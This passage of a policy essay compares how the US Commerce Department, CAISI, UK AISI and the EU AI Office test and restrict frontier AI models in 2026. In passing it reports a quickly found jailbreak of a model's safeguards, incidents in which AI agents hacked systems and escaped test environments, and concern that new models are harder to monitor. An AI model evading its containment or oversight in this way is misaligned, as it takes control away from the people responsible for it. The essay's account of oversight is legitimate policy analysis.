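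A better argument for the government is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a hosted model wrote code for a missile guidance system or drew up plans for a radar component, the user would clearly receive something controlled. A separate article in Just Security argues that this threat exists regardless of who holds the weights.

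But this argument supports a ban on certain answers, whereas Lutnick's order also stopped people from using Fable 5 to write letters or check tax rules. He named the two models rather than any category of output, and did not identify the controlled items that their answers would help someone build. Rozenshtein, who considers the legal framework at least plausible, writes that the department would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal dispute would then depend on what Amazon's researchers had shown.

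The government has the weaker case under export-control law as written, at least for ordinary use of a hosted model. But no court has decided the question, and judges often give the executive branch some latitude on national security.

### Transfers of weights

The department has a stronger legal case when a company hands over a model's weights, because the recipient then has the whole working model. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and according to the Harvard essay, access to them probably counts as a release of technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added certain model weights to the control list in January 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it does not enforce. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a new control in a holding category for items not yet on the list, which would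 at least let every developer know which capabilities concern the government.

A control on weights would have little effect on a hosted model's customers, because they never receive the weights. It would affect foreign employees who handle the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that these may include the researchers needed to repair a faulty safeguard.

It is also unclear whether the power would stop a developer from publishing weights for anyone to download. The regulations exempt software that has already been widely distributed, so BIS would have to act before the upload, and it might not learn of the plan in time. A court would then have to decide whether the First Amendment allows the government to forbid publication. The department's claim is therefore strongest over private transfers, such as a sale of weights to a foreign company, which are seldom how the public gets a model.

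### Kessler's account of the decision

S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that the June order had not gone through interagency review, and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications. An is-informed letter does not need their formal approval, so the Commerce Department could impose a worldwide restriction with fewer checks than a licence for a single shipment would get.

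Kessler's answer is easier to accept for the military-intelligence rule than for the emerging-technology provision, which applies only to technology that several departments have already identified. It is unclear from the testimony whether they had identified models like these.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Pressed on whether BIS had done this evaluation, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI.

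This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have thought so and still considered one gap dangerous. But the department has published no assessment from before 12 June, so outsiders cannot tell what its experts advised or whether Lutnick followed their advice.

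It is also not known what test the department applied. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two possibilities. Officials might control a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, in which case Anthropic's evidence about weaker models would largely settle the matter. Or they might control any model with a sensitive capability, even if rival models have it too, which would make that evidence irrelevant. Hoefer sees merit in acting early, since nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, but points out that the broader test could cover nearly every frontier model. The broader test is also easier to apply, because officials needn't track what every other model can do.

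Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler, the official who would send the letters, replied that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer stays outside the review process in the June executive order, and that companies are now aware of this. That comes close to admitting that export controls back up the voluntary review.

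Members of both parties were uneasy about the department's approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department now makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies rather than fund more enforcement, and Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. In an August letter, senators were still asking which officials make these decisions and how an affected company can contest one (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

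### What a court could review

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to seek public comment on most new rules and lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained. Congress has exempted functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the law's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with two narrow exceptions (50 U.S.C. § 4821). One guarantees a hearing before the Commerce Department imposes a civil penalty, but a company gets that hearing only after it has defied the department's order and risked prosecution.

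Anthropic therefore could not have won simply by showing that Lutnick had misjudged the jailbreak or given too few reasons. The exemption matters in practice because the Administrative Procedure Act was one of the grounds on which a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August in part of its separate dispute with the Pentagon (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026).

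A company can still argue that the order violates the Constitution, or that the department did something the statute does not allow at all. Courts set a high bar for the second argument when Congress has closed the ordinary route to judicial review, and an error of judgment is not enough. But whether a prompt and its answer amount to an export concerns the limits of the statute, so it is among the few questions a judge could still decide.

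Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June. Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, depended on Fable 5, and its developers include Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

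The case has no reported ruling. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which ended the harm an injunction would have prevented, so a judge might dismiss the suit as moot. Legion could answer that Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls. A future restriction may also end before a court rules on it, and even one that lasts less than three weeks can do serious commercial damage.

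### Other existing powers

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president make companies fill government orders first and direct materials and services to national defence. President Biden relied on it for the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110. The act is better suited to obtaining a model or information about one than to keeping a model from the public. The president may use its main powers to control general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence. That finding would be harder to make for a model, which a company can serve to millions of people, than for a metal in short supply.

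The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. In one respect it covers more than export controls do. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services, so the government would not have to treat an answer as exported technology. But Congress has barred the act's use against "informational materials", and Legion argues that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

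Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order under the same act, deals with foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology. According to the Harvard essay, it is a poor basis for the action against Anthropic because its drafters were concerned with imports. It would be a more natural basis for restricting a Chinese model in the United States.

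## The case for government testing without a veto: CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models that companies choose to submit and reports its findings to them and the rest of the government. It cannot block a release, although the department has used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. UK AISI does much the same job in Britain. Supporters of this arrangement consider the lack of a veto an advantage.

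A developer that needs a licensing agency's approval will probably show its model at its best, answer only the questions it has to, and have lawyers check the answers. It has less to lose by being frank with a body that can't punish it. It can hand over a version that will explain how to make a nerve agent, say which safeguards its own engineers worry about, and fix the faults the testers find before launch.

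A research body may also attract specialists who would never apply to be inspectors. Few people can test a frontier model well, and AI companies pay them more than a ministry can. UK AISI has nonetheless brought top technical talent into the British government, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Anyone with a decision to make can then use what these specialists learn, such as the developer, a minister, a regulator with the power to fine, or a hospital choosing a model.

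*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) defends voluntary testing on the ground that it already exists. It takes up a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which companies would share with CAISI any model that has materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. This would give officials time to identify threats and coordinate a response, and Congress would not have to pass a law.

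### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, which develops measurement methods and helps industry agree on voluntary standards. When the Trump administration renamed it, people expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI development, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI. It still works through voluntary agreements, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

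CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they provide for evaluations before release and for research on AI security. CAISI can also test models after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

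Testers who have a version of a model without safeguards can measure its abilities separately from the strength of its safeguards. This matters because the safeguards may fail after release, or a thief may steal the weights and remove the safeguards. A model with modest abilities and weak safeguards may be safer than a very capable one whose safeguards have held so far.

Five companies agreed to hand over such versions even though no statute required it, which is good evidence for the argument about candour. But Axios notes that the May announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release. Some of the companies may have seen voluntary testing as a way to avoid stricter rules. The government has kept the details of the agreements private, so outsiders don't know how early a company must submit a model or whether it can hold one back.

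The tests focus on hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. CAISI oversees Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group that brings in staff from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes TRAINS as a rapid-response group that has not disclosed its benchmarks. The group's makeup partly answers the claim that only security agencies know enough to judge a model, since a civilian body can borrow their experts and still run the tests itself. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

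### Money, leadership and legal standing

CAISI operates on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article, an Associated Press report, calls CAISI "tiny" and says it has been losing staff.

CAISI has also lost two directors in a year. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left in April 2026 after four days, reportedly under pressure. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

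The White House has meanwhile become more involved in CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

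Some people think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings. The move also weakens the argument about candour, because a developer may be less frank with testers who report to Cairncross, whose office also handles the customer lists for early access to covered models.

An administration can reorganise CAISI this easily partly because Congress has never passed a law establishing it. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the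 amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on hiring "critical technical experts". The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and Congress would then have to approve the spending separately, because an authorisation only permits it.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its institute in November 2023, the same month as the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rather than a regulator with its own powers. The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies that the institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year.

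Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute highly effective and credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it, including some in the United States. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The institute has thus influenced how others test models even where it has no access itself.

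The British government has long promised an AI bill, but in November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving it that power would require legislation. Such a law might be hard to enforce against an unreleased model on a server in California, though Parliament could make testing a condition of selling the model in Britain.

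### The American request to test first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies finished their reviews. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation: "Because they're American companies".

The request concerned the order of testing, which can matter a great deal. If American agencies kept a covered model for the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, British testers would get it no earlier than the first trusted partners. The testers would then find any flaws too late to change the safeguards for the first users.

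According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. The company had therefore held one back before the request became public. It may have had its own reasons, or officials may already have made the request privately.

The administration reversed its position on 11 October, 17 days after the Politico report. American developers can again give the institute early access without angering the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carries a Reuters summary of a Telegraph article. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November, also describe access as restored. Developers can still refuse access, and Washington could again ask them to.

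It was also the second interruption in four months, since the institute had lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The British government had done nothing to provoke either loss and had no legal way to prevent them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on privileged access. They suggest that it make Inspect the industry standard, help set requirements for private firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and research ways to verify what AI systems are doing. They also think a country outside the two AI superpowers can act as an honest broker. These projects would survive another dispute with Washington, but they would give the institute less influence over any particular release.

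### Two evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Testers don't need a developer's consent if the weights are public. Both institutes have evaluated V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek has no agreement with CAISI like the ones the five American companies have.

CAISI compared it with other language models on nine widely used public benchmarks covering hacking, programming, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. It added PortBench, an internal test in which a model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language, then combined the results into an overall capability ranking. An internal test is useful because a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without making it more capable.

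The British evaluation covered only hacking, but it compared leading open models with closed ones over time. UK AISI found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, leading open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

Neither evaluation changed the release of V4 Pro, because DeepSeek had already published the weights. The British finding is still useful for decisions about other models. If the gap also holds for models as capable as Mythos, the organisations that received it early have roughly four to seven months to repair their software before attackers can download a similar tool. Officials can use this estimate to judge how long to keep a release limited and how urgently a power company should fix its systems.

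### Findings that bind nobody

Suppose CAISI discovers that an unreleased model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It can tell the developer, which may strengthen the safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. It can also tell the Commerce Secretary, who may use export controls even though their legal basis is doubtful. If it tells the public, customers and journalists can pressure the company.

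The Associated Press reports that CAISI has recently stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on how safely AI systems perform had stopped appearing. The article contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls, publish the data and prescribe national standards. Car buyers can look up the results, but a hospital choosing between two AI models can learn nothing from an evaluation CAISI does not publish. The claim that testing informs everyone's decisions is therefore more convincing for UK AISI than for CAISI at present.

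The government need not follow CAISI's findings either. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, restricted Fable 5 even though, by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers thought highly of its safeguards. And if assessing the risk was CAISI's job, as Kessler told Congress, a company that lends CAISI a model may be giving the department evidence to use against the company, even though CAISI has no powers of its own.

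Testers also miss weaknesses. The US government and UK AISI helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Amazon's researchers found a way around them within days. A veto would probably not have helped, because testers who believed the safeguards were strong would have had no reason to use it. This counts against relying heavily on any single round of tests, whether or not the testers can block a release.

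Testing without a veto works best when the developer wants to know about a problem and has time to fix it, and worst when the developer disagrees with the testers about the risk and thinks a rival is about to overtake it. Even then, advance warning lets officials alert hospitals and utilities before the model comes out, but it does not stop the release.

### OpenAI's proposal for compulsory testing

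OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, published on 2 June 2026, proposed a way to remove the dependence on consent. Khan (2026) annotated the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, Congress would require the most capable models to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would measure what a model can do, test the safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision and have to publish the findings along with its response. The law would also say when an updated version needed a new evaluation, so that a company would not need one after every small change.

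This would solve several problems with the present arrangement. No company could refuse to take part, and CAISI could not suppress a finding, because the developer would have to disclose it. A company that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to explain its decision publicly, and opponents could cite the evaluation against it in court if the model did serious harm. OpenAI's blueprint says there should be no blanket exemption from liability for severe harms.

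Khan thinks disclosure and liability are adequate for most risks, and sees value in not having a single government censor between a company and its customers. Disclosure and liability are weakest against the worst risks, because a lawsuit cannot undo an engineered epidemic and a published warning does not stop a company from releasing the model. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint appeared, Anthropic proposed a regime in which the government could block a model that failed its tests.

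The blueprint also sets a legal deadline for CAISI's tests. If CAISI misses it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer may release the model without penalty. OpenAI is reasonable to worry about delay, since an agency that never finishes its tests can block a model without deciding to. But the deadline weakens the testing requirement if CAISI lacks the capacity to test models in time.

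Suppose the law allows 30 days for each evaluation and CAISI has the staff to run two at a time. If five developers submit models in the same week, CAISI tests two of them, and after 30 days the other three companies can legally release their models untested, with no completed evaluation to publish. Such crowding is likely because companies often launch models close together to answer a rival. A developer could also let the deadline pass by answering the testers' questions slowly, unless the law paused the deadline until it replied.

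Khan observes that the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Under the usual precautionary rule, by contrast, a product stays off the market until the regulator has finished. Khan suggests either funding CAISI in proportion to the number of models it must test or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example, another 30 days would let CAISI test two more models, and only one would be released untested. However, the longer the extension, the more the system resembles a temporary veto, which OpenAI wanted to avoid.

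### How much testing governments can do

CAISI's 40 evaluations come to about two a month if they all date from after its first agreements in August 2024. Whether that is enough for a handful of leading developers depends on the depth of the evaluations, which varies greatly. Running a model through public benchmarks is far less work than mounting a determined attack on its safeguards, such as the one that preceded the launch of Fable 5.

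Khan sees expert staff and secure computers for classified work as bigger obstacles than computing power, because running a model for tests costs much less than training it. OpenAI suggests letting CAISI use the fast hiring rules that Congress created for the government's semiconductor programme. Khan replies that these rules speed up hiring but don't close the gap in pay. Many of the people CAISI needs have worked for the companies it would test and may want to return to them, so Khan also wants conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before people move between CAISI and those companies.

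For some dangers, money would not be enough because there is no accepted way to measure them. Khan gives two examples from the blueprint: loss of human control over an AI system, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI wants CAISI to work out methods with the developers. CAISI would struggle without their knowledge, but a company that helps write a test can steer it towards what its own models do well. Khan wants CAISI to publish the methods, have independent experts check them, and keep the final say over their content.

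The blueprint also relies on certified private assessors to supplement CAISI. Khan questions whether these assessors are needed while there are only about five frontier developers, because government staff could assess that many companies themselves and would not depend on the companies for fees.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models and standards under the June executive order. These centres already have technical staff, secure buildings and working relationships with the security agencies. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not rely on the developers for money. The paper acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost. The proposal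 was written for the NSA's classified hacking benchmark, but CAISI could use the same centres to get through a queue of models before a deadline.

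## The case for published duties enforced by a regulator: the EU AI Office

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 when there were no published criteria for it to meet, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey a letter whose legal basis lawyers still dispute. People who favour published duties want to prevent both situations. They want a legislature to set out every developer's duties in a public statute. A regulator would then investigate suspected breaches and fine companies that had broken the rules, and companies could challenge the fines in court.

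Such a law lets a developer plan, because before training a model it can look up the duties that apply to a model of that size and the maximum penalty for neglecting them. Its rivals have the same duties, regardless of their relationship with the minister. Customers and journalists can also read the law and ask whether a company has complied, which they cannot do with the framework the White House withheld. A regulator with statutory powers can demand access to a model, whereas CAISI and UK AISI depend on the developer's consent.

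The European Union's AI Act is the most developed law of this kind. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. Developers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication.

EU lawmakers amended the act in 2026 through a package called the digital omnibus. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. They also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, effective 2 December 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The postponement does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models,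 as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while lawmakers were still negotiating.

### Models with systemic risk

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties apply to many fairly ordinary models. The Commission's guidelines define the threshold as 10^23 operations of training compute and an ability to generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

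The heavier duties apply only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". This class covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the number in California's SB 1047. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can consider test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to a Commission question-and-answer page. It can also amend the threshold as technology changes, without a new statute.

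A developer can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains the procedure). The compute threshold therefore mainly determines who has to make the case about a model's risk, which is the developer for models above it and the Commission for models below it.

Article 52, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. A company can work out the compute from its training plan, so the Commission may well receive the notice months before release. Its ability to act in time depends a good deal on this early warning.

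The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. They also cover open-weight models with systemic risk. The act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but only if the model poses no systemic risk. The American framework exempts open-weight models altogether.

### The safety framework and the model report

Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four further duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

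The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and more than a thousand companies, academics and civil-society groups could comment. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance.

A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security must produce two documents. The first is a safety framework covering all its most advanced models. In it, the company explains how it will look for four kinds of danger: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The company also states in advance how much of each risk it would accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level.

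The second document, the model report, covers a single model. It contains the test results, a description of the safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The company must give the report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, though a company acting in good faith may send an interim version and complete it within 15 working days. Under the Code, independent evaluators should also assess the model. A company can skip this if it cannot find qualified evaluators or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

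Suppose a company's framework commits it not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company has to add safeguards and test again, and it has promised under the Code not to go ahead while the risk remains unacceptable. This is a release standard, but the company chose the acceptable level of risk and judges whether the model meets it. The AI Office can say that the level is too lax or the tests too weak, but the company does not need its approval before the launch.

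*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still meet every duty in the act and show in some other way that it complies. Signing may reduce a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

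The AI Office's weak point is that it learns most of what it knows from the companies it regulates. A company that understated its compute could escape the heavier duties entirely, and EU officials would have no simple way to find out. In November 2026, three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, asking the EU to build the capacity to check developers' statements about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

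### The Commission's powers, from a letter to a recall

A developer can release a model in the EU without approval, however capable the model is. If the developer has notified the Commission and sent its report, it can launch the same day. It is free to proceed unless the Commission uses its powers to intervene.

The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as the AI Office's first tool of choice. In these dialogues, the Office's staff and the company's engineers discuss how the company assesses risk. The Commission reserves the formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

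The mildest formal power is to request documents and information. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to establish whether the company complies. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the documents are in order. The European Commission's current text of *Article 92* lets the Office demand access to the model for these evaluations and appoint outside experts to carry them out.

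*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines the extent of that access. The Commission may ask for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. It may also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot record the test questions and train the next model on them. When the Commission picks an outside expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. UK AISI has to negotiate for such access and can lose it suddenly.

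Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 93*, the Commission may also request that a developer comply with certain duties, or reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers during talks to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Lutnick's settlement with Anthropic also rested on promises, but it left him free to reopen the matter.

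Finally, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The European Commission's current text of *Article 101* allows a fine when a company intentionally or negligently breaks the act's rules, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a request to change or withdraw one.

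Before fining a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the whole file. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each formal step in an investigation, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years. These safeguards account for much of the European approach's appeal to companies, but they also make it slow.

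### Who does what

The AI Office investigates companies and evaluates models, while the Commission makes the formal decisions, including those on fines and binding commitments. The Office is a department of the Commission, whose commissioners are politicians, so it is less insulated from politics than an independent agency would be.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. The panel's most useful power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that can prompt the Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk or the Office to evaluate it. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and most work in academia.

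The Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, but the Board cannot forbid the evaluation. National authorities have little say over the models themselves, but they enforce other parts of the act against most products built with AI. If a Spanish bank builds a chatbot on another company's model, a Spanish authority checks that the chatbot tells customers it isn't human. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the product and the model it runs on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this division and adds that the Office has opened a confidential channel for employees of AI companies to report violations.

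The Court of Justice of the European Union reviews the Commission's decisions and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company can also challenge an order to withdraw a model, but the order stays in force unless a judge suspends it. The company may therefore have to comply first and contest the order later, as Anthropic did in June. But a European judge could examine whether the Commission had the facts and the law right, while Congress has barred courts from most such review of American export controls.

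### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August the Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill, which varied that spring. After Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI approached the Commission about giving it access to OpenAI's models, while talks with Anthropic were more difficult, according to The Decoder. By June Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, noted at the time that from August companies would have to give access where necessary.

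The first real cases, the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, came to light just before the powers took effect. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is some evidence that a duty to report incidents works even before the regulator can impose fines.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one. The questions covered security, safety and copyright. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under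 Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the Office, had found the Office very cooperative until then and took the requests as a sign that the time for preparation was over.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission is investigating the two companies over the break-ins. Virkkunen has not named the companies in public. She told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests covered security, among other things, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected,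 and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

The investigation may fail because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development that takes place before a developer puts a model on the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the tests under investigation. On a literal reading they have a good argument, at least for a model that nobody outside the company had used. The Commission can answer that the duty to notify may arise while a model is still in training, so lawmakers cannot have meant to exempt the whole period before release. The exemption is a weaker defence if the model was already on sale when it escaped from a test.

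By late November 2026, the Commission had not announced any fines under these rules or any requests to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. There is also no public record of the AI Office delaying a launch. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 in June, but that was because of the order from Washington. The November letter to EU leaders urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

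The Office may not have the staff for that. In July it had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. More than 30 companies received the August requests, so if all of them replied, the Office had roughly one regulation and compliance employee per company. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank that also signed the November letter, recommended in a report that the Office have at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare.

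Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and that its first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Nearly four months in, the Office had only sent letters. But competition and privacy cases in Brussels commonly take years, and a regulator that lost its first case in court because it was unprepared would find the second harder. American pressure gives the Office another reason to be careful. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price".

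### Whether the Commission can act before a dangerous release

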